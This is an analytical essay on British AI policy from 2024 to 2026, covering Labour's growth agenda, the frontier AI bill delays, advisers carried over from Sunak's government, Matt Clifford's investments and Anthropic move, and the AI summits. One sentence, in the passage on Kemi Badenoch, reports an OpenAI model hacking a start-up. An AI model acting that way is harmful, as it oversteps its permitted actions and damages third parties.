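Much of Labour's growth agenda came before Trump's return. Kyle commissioned the Action Plan in July 2024, when Joe Biden was president and the American government was setting up joint safety tests with Britain. Clifford wrote most of it while Biden was still in office. The shelving of the Edinburgh supercomputer, the search for private data-centre investment and the preference for existing regulators date from the same period or earlier. Had ministers wanted to copy Washington in 2024, they would have moved towards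 safety.

British decisions matched American preferences most closely in 2025. Britain refused the Paris declaration in February, renamed the Institute three days later, kept putting off the frontier AI bill and signed the Tech Prosperity Deal in September. Britain sometimes moved before the United States, dropping "safety" from its Institute's name while the American testing body was still called the AI Safety Institute. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* notes that many people saw the Paris refusal as a reversal, given Labour's earlier plan to regulate AI.

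Other British choices went against Washington or the large American companies. Britain kept its digital services tax and online safety rules through more than a year of tariff threats, and did not adopt American food standards. Ministers withdrew a copyright proposal that AI developers wanted. The Institute published its critical findings about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 28 September 2026, four days after Politico's report, according to the list of posts on AISI's website.

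Burnham went further in New York that month, calling for a "single set of global principles and standards" for AI, and Trump dismissed any worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". A government that mainly wanted to agree with the president would not have chosen that subject for the trip. Burnham still tried to limit the disagreement, telling reporters he was looking for a "sweet spot" between innovation and safety.

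Alignment with Washington therefore better explains what Britain avoided in 2025 than what it pursued. Ministers already wanted data centres and AI in public services before Trump took office. Britain could lead on AI safety and stay close to the United States under Biden, but once Trump replaced him, ministers had more to lose by pressing for binding rules or signing declarations that the new administration opposed.

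The delay to the frontier AI bill is the hardest decision to classify. Repeated postponements suited the Trump administration, and fear of a dispute may well have prolonged the delay. But ministers had already left the bill off the list of bills in the King's Speech of July 2024, six months before Trump returned to office.

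## What ministers believed, and which advisers stayed

Little in ministers' speeches suggests that, after the election, they stopped believing frontier AI was dangerous. Keir Starmer and Rachel Reeves had never shown much alarm in public. Peter Kyle had shown more, and he still described the dangers as serious after he became technology secretary.

### In opposition

Starmer set out his views on AI at London Tech Week in June 2023, five months before the Bletchley summit. He said Britain was "nowhere near where we need to be" on regulation, The Independent reported. Tech Monitor reported that he wanted an "overarching regulatory framework", which would have gone further than Sunak's plans. But the risks he named were misinformation and job losses, according to the technology news site UKTN (2023). City AM's *What we learned from Keir Starmer on AI* described him as "light on threats of existential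 wipeout".

After Sunak declined to "rush to regulate", Labour promised to make companies report to the government before training models above a certain level of capability. Companies would also have to carry out safety tests with independent oversight, according to LBC's *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements*. In February 2024 Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, told the BBC, "We will move from a voluntary code to a statutory code", as Silicon UK's *Labour Would Bring In Mandatory AI Safety Testing* reported.

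On 12 June 2024, three weeks before the election, Kyle said Labour would "legislate to require the frontier AI labs to release their safety data". But he also said, "We don't seek to disrupt the voluntary code" (Davies, 2024, *Labour promises to get tougher on AI safety*). By then he was presenting the law mainly as a way to make companies keep promises they had already made.

These pledges are only moderate evidence that Labour believed in what it was promising. It made the first of them in response to Sunak's refusal to legislate, and an opposition party can demand tougher rules without having to face the companies or the American government.

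Reeves seems to have approached AI as an economic question from the start. In July 2024 she linked it to productivity. Before the election, an article for Progressive Britain, a Labour group, cited her view that investment in digital technology depended on economic stability. The article also criticised Conservative ministers for putting far more energy into frontier AI safety than into helping small firms adopt technology, so the case for adoption already had supporters in the party before Labour had to write a budget.

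### In office

Early in his time as technology secretary, Kyle said the government needed "a sense of humility" in dealing with technology companies, according to Shearer and Davies's (2026) critical essay on Labour's AI policy. By January 2025 Starmer was promising to "mainline AI into the veins" of the country and describing the "global race of our lives", according to Global Government Forum. A month later, Kyle warned in Munich about losing control of advanced AI.

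Starmer remained interested in practical effects until the end of his premiership. In June 2026 he told London Tech Week that it was "always tempting to jump straight to the future" (Starmer (2026), in *Prime Minister’s speech at London Tech Week 2026*), but he preferred to begin with "what we do know". His first example was a former soap factory in Warrington.

Starmer changed his mind about regulation. In 2023 he wanted it sooner, and in 2025 he wanted to test AI before regulating it. But he had not publicly argued that frontier AI might be catastrophic, so he had no such belief to abandon. Kyle still believed in the danger but no longer treated his promise to legislate as urgent. Speeches are an imperfect guide to what ministers believe, since they adapt them to their audience, and Kyle gave his gravest warning to a room of defence officials. Still, the record better fits a change in what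 ministers were prepared to do about the risk than a change in how large they thought it was.

### The Tony Blair Institute

Tony Blair, the former Labour prime minister, was the most prominent outside advocate of Labour's growth agenda. In a private meeting after the election, he told Kyle there was "no other solution to productivity, no other route to growth", according to *Blair bids to build own AI tools to rival Palantir* by Democracy for Sale, a news site that investigates money and lobbying in politics.

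The Tony Blair Institute is far larger than rival British think tanks. Its turnover in 2023 was $145.3 million, while Policy Exchange had an income of £4.3 million in 2023-24. The New Statesman reports that Larry Ellison's foundation has given or pledged the institute at least £257 million since 2021. Ellison co-founded Oracle, an American software company with a commercial interest in who gets access to Britain's public data.

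UnHerd noted that two new cabinet ministers, Pat McFadden and Wes Streeting, attended a Blair Institute conference on AI in public services five days after the election. The Institute also had people inside DSIT. It hired a senior civil servant who led the government's AI programme, then lent them back to the department to do their old job, according to openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute*. The Ellison Institute of Technology, which Ellison also funds, and Faculty, a British AI company, placed staff there too.

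Some of these links began while Labour was in opposition. Kyle's entries in the MPs' register of interests, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, show that Faculty lent him an AI adviser for one day a week from May 2024, a donation worth £36,000. The consultancy Public Digital also lent him a member of staff, Emily Middleton. DSIT later made her a director general, one of its most senior officials, under an exception to the usual recruitment rules, according to a question in Parallel Parliament's *Emily Middleton* (2024).

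Opposition parties have little money for research, so they often borrow staff. But an organisation that lends a future minister policy staff can shape his ideas before civil servants have a chance to challenge them. Blair's own conversations with Kyle probably mattered less, since the only one with a public date was in September 2024, two months after Kyle commissioned the Action Plan.

### What the meeting records show

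Ministers publish lists of their meetings with outside organisations. The Guardian's *Minister accused of being too close to big tech* (2025) counted 28 meetings between Kyle and people from or close to the technology industry from July to December 2024. He met them nearly 70% more often than his Conservative predecessor, Michelle Donelan, had. Five of the meetings were about disinformation during that summer's riots, and almost all the others were about "investment" or "opportunities". Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister “too cosy” with Google and Amazon* (2025) found another 15 meetings with Google, Anthropic, Amazon, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia or their representatives in the first three months of 2025.

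Ministers across government met Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft 90 times in Labour's first six months, and senior officials met them another 47 times, according to Democracy for Sale's *Revealed*. Gina Neff, a professor of responsible AI, told the site that many people in civil society had found the previous government easier to talk to about technology.

The published entries contain very little about what happened in these meetings. One line in DSIT (2025), the department's own list, reads "To discuss Oracle Whitepaper on digital transformation of the NHS". It does not record what Oracle wanted or how Kyle replied.

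mySociety's *Opening up government ministers’ meetings with lobbyists* (2023) explains that ministers may omit meetings they consider private or political from the lists. The disclosure rules also have a gap for special advisers and other senior officials. Varun Chandra, Starmer's business envoy, held 16 undisclosed meetings with American technology executives, which The Guardian uncovered only after four freedom of information requests.

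A few meetings have fuller notes, which are much better evidence. On 24 July 2024 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agreed to act as a "sense check" from industry on the government's work on AI opportunities, legislation and safety. Two days later Kyle announced the Action Plan. Hassabis may have influenced its contents, but the government had decided to commission it before this meeting, since Clifford's appointment as its author began on 22 July.

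The notes of a call with Amazon Web Services that September are more awkward for Kyle. The company's chief executive raised the Competition and Markets Authority, the independent regulator then investigating two of Amazon's interests, including its stake in Anthropic. Kyle called himself the "sector's champion" and said he "would advocate" for Amazon. Later that month the regulator decided not to pursue the Anthropic case. The notes show a minister siding with a company against the regulator investigating it, though not that he caused the decision.

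The records show that large companies had frequent access to ministers, who mostly discussed investment with them. This does not prove that the companies persuaded ministers to want growth, because a government that already wants investment will seek out investors. Kyle defended the meetings in roughly those terms in July 2025, saying "That's how you deliver value for the public" (City AM's *Peter Kyle hits back*). He also had a larger digital brief than Donelan, which accounts for some of the increase.

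Access alone does not determine policy, since similar companies had it under the Conservatives. UKTN (2024) found that Google, Meta and OpenAI were among those meeting senior DSIT staff in early 2024, when the government still put safety first.

Technology companies may have had more effect on the frontier AI bill. Kyle discussed AI regulation with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta in August 2024, after ministers had left the bill out of the King's Speech but before they delayed it again. Without notes of that discussion, outsiders cannot tell whether the companies asked for the delay.

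### People who served both parties

At least six people who had senior public roles in AI or science under the Conservatives also held them under Labour.

| Person | Under the Conservatives | Under Labour |
|---|---|---|
| Matt Clifford | Sunak's representative for the Bletchley summit, August to November 2023; member of the Institute's advisory board | Author of the Action Plan; Starmer's AI adviser, January to July 2025 |
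| Ian Hogarth | Chair of the Taskforce, then of the Institute | Still chair of the Institute in July 2026 |
| Jade Leung | Joined the team that became the Institute, October 2023 | The Institute's chief technology officer; prime minister's AI adviser, August 2025 to September 2026; then the Institute's vice-chair |
| Henry de Zoete | Sunak's AI adviser, 2023 to July 2024 | DSIT's investment and AI adviser, March to August 2026; then director of the Institute |
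| Patrick Vallance | Government chief scientific adviser, April 2018 to April 2023 | Science minister, July 2024 to July 2026 |
| Ollie Ilott | Senior official in Sunak's private office; founding director of the Institute | Interim director general for AI at DSIT from August 2025 |

De Zoete's career is the most surprising. He had worked for Michael Gove, a Conservative minister, and was digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign to take Britain out of the European Union (Trendall (2026), in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*). Under Sunak he led the work on Bletchley and setting up the Institute, and was one of Britain's two lead negotiators for Seoul, according to *Henry De Zoete*, his government biography. Labour hired him in March 2026 to attract investment. That August he became director of the Institute, as UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to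 top team* (2026) reported. In November he and Nate Burnikell, the Institute's strategy chief, signed a letter to Andy Burnham as its directors (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

Leung moved in the other direction, from safety towards growth. She had been governance lead at OpenAI, and her publications include work on regulating frontier AI and testing models for extreme risks, according to GovAI's *Jade Leung*. Starmer's government asked her to help Britain "unlock the benefits and prepare for the impacts" of AI (*Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*). When she left that post, Narayan thanked her for building up the Institute and establishing AI growth zones. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) adds that she would also give security advice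 to the AI Taskforce, a newer body than the 2023 taskforce.

Ilott's promotion put both agendas under one official, because his job at DSIT covered "AI opportunities" as well as the Institute, according to *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. Vallance is the weakest example of continuity in frontier AI policy, because he left his scientific post in April 2023, well before Bletchley. As a Labour minister, he was responsible for science generally and later nuclear power, according to his biography, *Lord Vallance*.

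### What continuity does to policy

A new government usually loses some of its predecessor's knowledge because political advisers leave with their ministers, but Labour lost less of it on AI. De Zoete had helped negotiate the promises companies made in Seoul, and Hogarth and Leung knew how the Institute tested models and which companies had been difficult about access.

Experienced advisers also bring proposals with them. Clifford was officially appointed to write the Action Plan for only six weeks, from 22 July to 3 September 2024, though work on the text continued. Someone new to government would have struggled to produce 50 recommendations so quickly. Clifford already knew the Institute and had spent his career investing in start-ups, and he recommended more support for both.

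The third advantage is contacts with the frontier developers. Clifford's brief as Starmer's adviser included acting as an ambassador to leading AI companies, according to the Kennedy Trust's *Harnessing the power of AI*. The Guardian reported that he attended many of Kyle's meetings with such companies in early 2025. An adviser who had asked a company for early access to its models could now ask the same people to invest in Britain. This was efficient, but it kept policy within a small circle of people who had little reason to ask whether the two requests might conflict.

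Kobie's *Who is Matt Clifford?* cites a critic who told the Financial Times it was "puzzling" that Clifford could go from running the safety summit to "basically crafting" AI strategy. The simplest explanation is that he had different instructions. Sunak wanted a summit on frontier risks, and Kyle gave him terms of reference that covered only growth.

If ministers had decided that frontier AI was harmless, they would have had little reason to choose Leung, whose field was extreme risk, as the prime minister's adviser. Ilott's promotion is weaker evidence of their views than the choice of advisers, because British civil servants are expected to serve whichever party is in power, while ministers could have picked other advisers.

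This inference has two problems. People who objected to the growth agenda may have left or refused jobs, so those who stayed may not be a fair sample of Sunak's team. Several of those who stayed had also always believed in both safety and growth. De Zoete had founded a technology company and Clifford had invested in others long before Bletchley, so neither had to change his views to promote growth. Their careers make it unlikely that many advisers changed their minds, but don't explain why ministers gave new instructions. The government's need for investment and its fear of a quarrel with Washington are better explanations for that.

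### Clifford's investments

Clifford had a large financial stake in the industry he was advising on. He co-founded Entrepreneur First, an investment firm with holdings in 449 technology companies, and had dozens more in his own name, according to a list that Democracy for Sale obtained under freedom of information law. At least eight of the firm's companies were involved in the Startup Coalition, a lobby group that supported letting AI developers train on copyrighted work, which Clifford had also argued for.

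The public register was much shorter. DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025) lists about 40 direct holdings, including Faculty and the San Francisco Compute Company, which rents out computing power. It lists Entrepreneur First as a single entry. According to Democracy for Sale's *Starmer’s top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt*, Clifford had also told DSIT about his role in an AI investment fund at Hakluyt, a consultancy, but the department left it out of the register.

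His post as Starmer's adviser was unpaid, and he reported to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to Clark (2025), in *Matt Clifford*. The register sets out the conditions he accepted:

- make no new investments in AI, computing or digital skills
- take no part in decisions to buy or sell existing investments in those fields
- stay out of all public purchasing decisions
- try to sell his shares in Faculty, for no more than their value when he signed the agreement
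- give Entrepreneur First no investment advice in those fields until ten weeks after leaving the post

These restrictions were serious, and Clifford sold his whole stake in Faculty. He said he believed the restrictions dealt properly with any conflict. They would have worked well for decisions about a single company, such as a contract with Faculty.

The conditions worked less well for general policy. Another required him to withdraw from matters in which he had a financial interest, but cheaper computing or faster public purchasing could benefit hundreds of his companies at once, and an adviser on AI opportunities could hardly withdraw from all of that. The conditions applied to a post that began on 13 January 2025, the day the government published the Action Plan, and the register lists none for the months when he was writing the plan.

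Beeban Kidron, a film director and member of the House of Lords, argued that ministers who listen only to those who gain from a policy will be told it is a good idea. This criticism is stronger than an accusation of self-dealing, for which there is no evidence. Clifford could have been sincere and still have seen AI as an investor does.

Matt Clifford stepped down as Starmer's adviser at the end of July 2025 for family reasons, according to TechMarketView's *AI adviser Matt Clifford steps down from government role* (2025). He remained chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

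### The move to Anthropic

On 2 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Clifford would lead its dealings with governments outside North America. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* (2026) reported that he had planned to remain chair of ARIA, which paid Anthropic for a commercial licence.

Officials had known about Clifford's conflict of interest since 31 July. McDonald (2026), the science minister, said in a letter to Parliament that they had assessed it and agreed safeguards in August. Clifford would withdraw from decisions that might benefit Anthropic, and could not use what he learned at ARIA to help the company. ARIA and Anthropic said he had no part in their commercial talks.

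Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, was not satisfied and wrote to Narayan on 4 September that the arrangement created a "clear conflict of interest" (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). She asked whether the government thought any conflict was too serious to manage by having someone withdraw from decisions. Three days later Clifford announced his resignation as chair, saying he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work.

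Jonathan Reynolds, the business and science secretary, asked Clifford to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor, according to Jones (2026), in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*. Until then, ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards.

Nobody has alleged that Clifford acted improperly, and a job he took in 2026 is poor evidence of his motives in 2024. Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy raised a practical worry, telling the Guardian that former insiders who take detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company can weaken the state when it later wants to argue for caution. Clifford had helped to set up the Institute that tests Anthropic's models. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the Institute in the same week that it announced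 his appointment.

The problem crosses party lines. Sunak advises Anthropic and Microsoft, and George Osborne, a former Conservative chancellor, works for OpenAI. *British politicians under scrutiny as many move into AI industry roles* (Bicer, 2026) reports that the committee that vets such jobs barred Sunak from lobbying the government for Anthropic, and that he has said he will give his earnings from both companies to charity.

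In his letter, McDonald did not directly answer Onwurah's question about conflicts too serious to manage. He said he was confident in the safeguards for Clifford's last two months at ARIA, but had asked officials to look at ways to strengthen the department's rules.

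## How far Labour's AI policy departed from the Conservatives'

Labour inherited much of its AI policy and several of its advisers from the Conservatives. Conservative ministers had called AI a source of growth two years before the Bletchley summit, and Sunak declined to legislate for frontier models even while hosting the summit. Labour's turn towards growth therefore looks much sharper when compared with British policy in November 2023 than with policy in 2021.

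### Growth before Bletchley

The fullest statement of the earlier policy is the *National AI Strategy* (2021), a ten-year plan by Boris Johnson's government to make Britain a "global AI superpower". Ministers wanted the country to get "the highest amount of economic and productivity growth due to AI" and to have the world's "most pro-innovation regulatory environment".

Clifford's 2025 plan covers many subjects that were already government policy under Johnson. Johnson's ministers promised a review of national computing needs, new visas for AI specialists and a programme to spread AI in industries that made little use of it. They also planned to consider which government data to open up for AI models. The main differences are that Clifford asked for far more computing power and wanted the state to invest directly in AI companies.

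Safety had a small place in the 2021 strategy. Ministers' long-term actions included working with researchers and defence and security officials on how to "mitigate catastrophic risks". Sunak made safety the top priority in 2023, though he too connected it with growth. He said that October that "the future of AI is safe AI" and that leading on safety would bring Britain more jobs and investment. Kyle made a version of the same argument in Munich when he claimed that testing would help growth.

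### Leaving AI to existing regulators

In 2018 the Conservative government agreed with a House of Lords committee that a general law on AI would be inappropriate at that stage. Ministers defended this position in the 2021 strategy. They argued that the harm AI can do depends on how people use it, so regulators would have to settle the details case by case even under a general law. They also said that regulators had begun to respond and could act sooner than Parliament.

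Conservative ministers admitted that regulators might contradict one another and that some problems could fall between them. They promised to settle their approach in a white paper, a formal statement of policy, in early 2022, but the paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), appeared about a year late. Ministers kept the existing regulators and gave them five principles to apply: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to challenge decisions. The government promised in its press release to "avoid heavy-handed legislation which could stifle innovation", and rejected a single new regulator.

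Labour kept this system for most AI. In July 2025, Feryal Clark told MPs that existing regulators should oversee AI at the point of use, which was also the Conservatives' position in 2023.

### The Conservatives' own frontier law

In late 2023 Viscount Camrose, then a technology minister, ruled out new AI laws in the "short term", according to Computing's *UK government taking fresh look at AI regulation*. Within months his department explained why existing regulators might be unable to handle frontier models.

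*A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the UK government's response to the consultation on its white paper, gives a hypothetical example of an accountancy firm that buys recruitment software from a British supplier. The supplier built the software on a foreign company's general-purpose model, which had learned from biased hiring records, and the software rejects a clearly suitable candidate. She can bring a discrimination claim against the accountancy firm, and in limited circumstances the supplier may also be liable. But it is hard to hold the model's developer responsible, even though the developer may be the only one able to fix the fault.

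Ministers therefore made a case for "targeted binding requirements" on the few companies building the most capable models. They suggested deciding which models to cover by combining the computing power used to train them with tests of dangerous abilities, and changing the thresholds as the technology advanced. Developers might have to disclose information about their training data, manage risks and guard against misuse. These possible duties went further than the short bill on testing that Labour first planned.

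However, the Conservatives set no date for legislation, saying they would legislate "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do", once governments understood the risks better. Starmer's later promise to test and understand AI before regulating it was just as open-ended.

In April 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials had started work on an AI law. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024), the newspaper suggested that ministers might make it compulsory to submit large language models for safety assessment, as Labour's first bill would have done.

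Bloomberg's *UK starts drafting AI regulations for most powerful models* (2024) reported that no bill was imminent and that ministers would probably wait for the French summit before consulting. The article relied on unnamed sources, but Sunak's spokesman said publicly that all countries "would eventually need to introduce some form of AI legislation". The summit took place in February 2025, so a Conservative consultation might have begun around the time Labour missed its spring deadline.

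Bloomberg reported that officials also proposed letting people and companies opt out of having language models collect their work. The creative industries and technology firms already disagreed about copyright. Labour later proposed an opt-out too, then withdrew it.

### Seven instruments compared

The table compares policy under Sunak in 2023, Starmer in 2025 and Burnham in late 2026.

| Instrument | 2023 | 2025 | Late 2026 | Change since 2023, and why |
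|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law on frontier AI | None planned in the short term | Promised, but delayed twice | No frontier AI bill; a clause on AI-related cyber incidents before Parliament | Continued: testing is still voluntary |
| Compute | More than £1.5 billion promised, much of it without a budget | £2 billion for public computing | Expansion under way | Enlarged, after a cut in 2024: Labour eventually funded more than the Conservatives had promised |
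| Testing institute | Founded without legal powers | Renamed; bias dropped; budget roughly flat | Extra £120 million; help offered to other countries | Enlarged: more staff and money, despite the narrower remit |
| Public-sector adoption | Officials looking for uses in public services | National programme to test and spread uses | A Cabinet committee on AI's opportunities and risks | Enlarged: more projects, with named officials and deadlines |
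| Private investment | Tax relief for research, light regulation | Growth zones, agreements with developers | Zones continuing, some large projects stalled; a £500 million state fund | Enlarged: the state helps with power and land, and invests in companies |
| Summit diplomacy | First summit held at Bletchley | Paris declaration refused | AI safety first on Britain's G20 agenda | Reduced, then enlarged: Britain stood aside in Paris but later proposed a new agreement |
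| Ministers' language | Safety as the route to growth | Growth first, with safety as a condition | Human control first, with growth as a benefit | Reversed in 2025, and again in 2026 |

The mark for the law is the most debatable. Labour promised binding rules in its manifesto and the Conservatives did not, so anyone judging the parties by their promises would find a larger change. But developers had no more legal duty to let the Institute test their models in November 2026 than in November 2023. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The clause on cyber incidents would be a real but narrow change if Parliament passes it.

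Labour's £2 billion for compute is a quarter more than the £1.6 billion the Conservatives had promised by the election, but more than six times the £300 million already in place when Labour took over. Labour's fund for regulators was smaller than the Conservatives', at £3.6 million compared with the £10 million announced in February 2024 to build up regulators' AI expertise.

Labour also set much larger targets for the use of AI outside government. In her speech at the AI Adoption Summit (Kendall, 2026), Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, repeated her aim of making Britain the fastest country in the G7 to adopt AI. She wanted to train 10 million people by 2030, almost a third of the workforce. By April 2026 people had taken 1.7 million courses, equivalent to 17% of the target, but the number of people trained was probably lower because one person can take several courses.

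Ministers' language changed most, sometimes within days. On 1 October 2026, Narayan wanted a middle way between "boomerism" and "doomerism" and thought Westminster had too much doomerism, according to Politics Home's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). Eleven days later, he spoke of crossing "the threshold into the age of superintelligence" and called for machines that "leave us human beings in charge", according to LBC's *AI minister insists humans must remain in control of machines*.

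Burnham told a committee of senior MPs on 30 November that they should see that day as "the start of a new conversation about AI", according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. He changed policy without returning to Sunak's position in every respect. That same day 10 Downing Street quoted him as saying that AI could "create good jobs and drive growth", and his new Cabinet committee is to pursue the technology's opportunities as well as its safety.

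### The case for rupture

Labour's order of priorities is good evidence of a break with the Conservatives. Sunak's best-known AI policy was a safety summit, while Starmer's was a growth plan. *The Question the Machine Asks*, by Towler, a commentator sympathetic to the right-wing party Reform UK, cites RUSI's view that the Action Plan deliberately replaced safety with growth as the "organising principle".

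Labour ministers, including Starmer, also claimed to be doing something new. Kendall said in June 2026 that her government took "a different approach" because it believed in an active state working with business. The growth zones and the Sovereign AI Fund support that claim, since the Conservatives had relied more on tax relief and light regulation.

The government's plans for legislation are stronger evidence than its speeches. In the same speech, Kendall said that ministers would use their Regulating for Growth Bill to create the AI Growth Lab, a scheme for supervised product trials. The frontier AI bill still had no date. Ministers were therefore willing to find parliamentary time for AI when the purpose was to help companies bring products to market.

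In *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI*, an article in the left-wing magazine Chartist, Hansen argues that Labour abandoned its manifesto pledge in favour of "much weaker arrangements" in Kendall's bill. He blames a free-market approach promoted by American technology companies. He is right that the Growth Lab is no substitute for rules on frontier developers, but his main complaint is that Labour broke with its own manifesto. He calls the resulting policy "light-touch" and "pro-innovation", and the Conservatives also described their own policy as "pro-innovation".

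The most visible sign of a break is Labour's refusal to sign the Paris declaration, a decision Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact criticised. It suggests that Starmer's government cared less than Sunak's about keeping the summit process together. It does not show that ministers had lost interest in dangerous models, because the declaration was weak on safety.

### The case for continuity

Kyle and Hogarth said that the Institute's new name would not change its work, and they were largely right, except about its work on bias. Both parties preferred to negotiate with developers, and Labour kept using Sunak's advisers, which made a sudden change less likely.

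Towler's criticism of the Conservatives also supports the case for continuity, although he did not intend it to. He complains that they had "only a posture toward regulation", which was to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Labour kept that posture. It would have made an exception for the most powerful models, but the Conservatives had already outlined the same one in February 2024.

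After she left the government, Kendall raised a different doubt about the supposed break. In *Prepare or decline* (Kendall, 2026), she wrote that Britain would succeed at AI only if it became a top priority for government, and that this "has not been the case so far". She was arguing for more attention in the next spending review, so she had reason to understate what Labour had done. But few people were better placed to know how much the rest of the Cabinet cared, and her complaint suggests that the growth programme mattered less inside government than its launch events implied.

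Labour treated AI developers much as the Conservatives had, but broke sharply with them on where ministers put their effort and new money. It kept most of the domestic safety policy it inherited and built a much larger growth programme alongside it. The growth programme still set back safety, because the frontier AI bill needed parliamentary time and ministers' attention, and both were limited.

### What a Conservative government might have done

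If the Conservatives would have made the same choices after 2024, Labour's beliefs and promises explain less of the shift, and pressures on any British government explain more. The Conservatives set out their plans in their election manifesto, *Clear Plan. Bold Action. Secure Future*. They claimed that Britain was already leading global work on AI safety, and promised to continue investing more than £1.5 billion in computing, double the civil service's digital and AI expertise, and cut the average time for approving major infrastructure from four years to one.

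CMS's *How might AI be regulated following the UK general election?* (2024) noted that the Conservative manifesto left open whether the party would keep relying on existing regulators or consider legislation. Emma Woollcott, a lawyer quoted in Fitzmaurice's *Labour lays out its manifesto promises for UK tech*, thought it "vaguer" than Labour's pledge to regulate.

A re-elected Sunak would probably have kept the Institute he had founded and left existing regulators to oversee most AI. Like Labour, he would have wanted private data centres, and his planned changes to infrastructure approvals might have helped to get them built. Paying for the Edinburgh supercomputer the Conservatives had announced would have been harder, because they had also promised to cut employees' National Insurance to 6%. They might have delayed the project, though they would have had less reason than Labour to cancel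 it within weeks of the election.

A Conservative government would probably have delayed a law on frontier AI as well. Any consultation after the Paris summit would have begun just as Trump's administration was threatening tariffs over foreign technology rules, and Sunak already believed in not rushing to regulate. It is much harder to guess what he would have done at the summit itself. Sunak had started the summit series and might have worked harder to keep it focused on safety, but he would have faced the same weak text and the same American refusal to sign it.

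The Conservatives' conduct in opposition is mixed evidence of how far the two parties differ on AI. In early July 2026 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, warned against regulating so much that companies "don't even come here in the first place" (Koopman, 2026, *Kemi Badenoch*). "The cat's out of the bag," she said. "We can't control it." She also blamed high industrial energy prices for making Britain unattractive to data centres, much as OpenAI had when it paused Stargate UK.

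Later that month, after OpenAI revealed that one of its models had hacked a start-up, Badenoch called AI a growing "clear and present danger" to British and global security. She criticised Burnham for closing DSIT and leaving "one guy in Cabinet to look at AI", according to LBC's *Badenoch criticises move to close department and put ‘one guy in Cabinet’*. She did not propose a law on frontier models in either set of remarks. A government can treat AI as a security threat and still avoid regulating developers, which is roughly what Labour had done.

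This evidence is weak. Badenoch spoke two years after the election, in response to events that no one writing a manifesto in 2024 could have known about, and if the Conservatives had won, Sunak would have been prime minister. Opposition leaders can also criticise without having to deal with investors or the White House. Manifestos are little better as evidence. The day after the 2024 election, Lewis Silkin's *The Labour Party's perspective on data protection, technology and AI* (2024) judged that Labour seemed to be taking a "safety first approach", largely because of its plans for online safety. Anyone relying on Labour's manifesto that week would have expected a frontier AI law within a few years, with more confidence than anyone can have about what the Conservatives would have done.

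## Britain's part in the summits and in international safety work after 2024

The summit series that Britain began at Bletchley has no treaty or permanent secretariat. A different country hosts each summit, and the host invites the guests, chooses the subject and steers the closing text. Britain therefore lost most of its power over the summits once it stopped hosting them, but it continued to run or fund much of the technical work that had developed around them.

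### What a host controls

Sunak's government used its powers as host of the Bletchley summit to keep the guest list short but include China, limit the agenda to frontier AI and commission the expert report that Yoshua Bengio chairs. Britain shared these powers with South Korea in Seoul, and France took them over for the third summit.

The French government held a very different event. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, recounts that the event brought in 100 countries and added four days of scientific and cultural activities. Banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction". The organisers sidelined the scientists behind the Safety Report and left the promises companies had made in Seoul out of the programme.

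Britain could object to such changes but not stop them. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI* describes how each summit took on the character of its host. Bletchley was about existential risk (the danger that AI might destroy humanity), Seoul about innovation and security, Paris about economic and social effects, and New Delhi about development and inclusion.

Each summit host hands over mainly to the next. The Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports that Switzerland worked closely with India on its offer to host, and that the final decision would come at the New Delhi summit. A founding host keeps only informal advantages, such as experienced officials, contacts in other governments and any institutions it continues to fund.

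| Summit | Britain's role | Who led for Britain | Main closing text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Host | Rishi Sunak, prime minister | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Co-host | Rishi Sunak, by video | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | Guest | Peter Kyle, technology secretary | Refused |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Guest | David Lammy, deputy prime minister | Signed |
| Geneva, June 2027 | Guest, as a former host | Not yet known | Joint declaration planned |

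### Growth and a signature in New Delhi

Starmer did not attend the Paris summit or lead the delegation to New Delhi, but he sent his deputy, David Lammy, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to New Delhi to promote the Action Plan's message. Before the summit, the UK government's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth, unlock new jobs* (2026) called AI "the engine of renewal" and promised faster diagnoses and quicker council services. It mentioned safety standards once, in a quotation from Lammy.

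According to the same press release, Indian firms had invested £1.3 billion in Britain around the time of Starmer's visit to Mumbai the previous October, and British firms earned more than £47.5 billion from their business in India. Ministers evidently treated the summit partly as a trade mission.

Britain also announced support for three projects under a programme called AI for Development:

- a hub to make AI work in 40 African languages, which could benefit up to 700 million people
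- a computing centre for African researchers and companies at the University of Cape Town, in partnership with Canada
- an observatory to support responsible AI in South and South-East Asia

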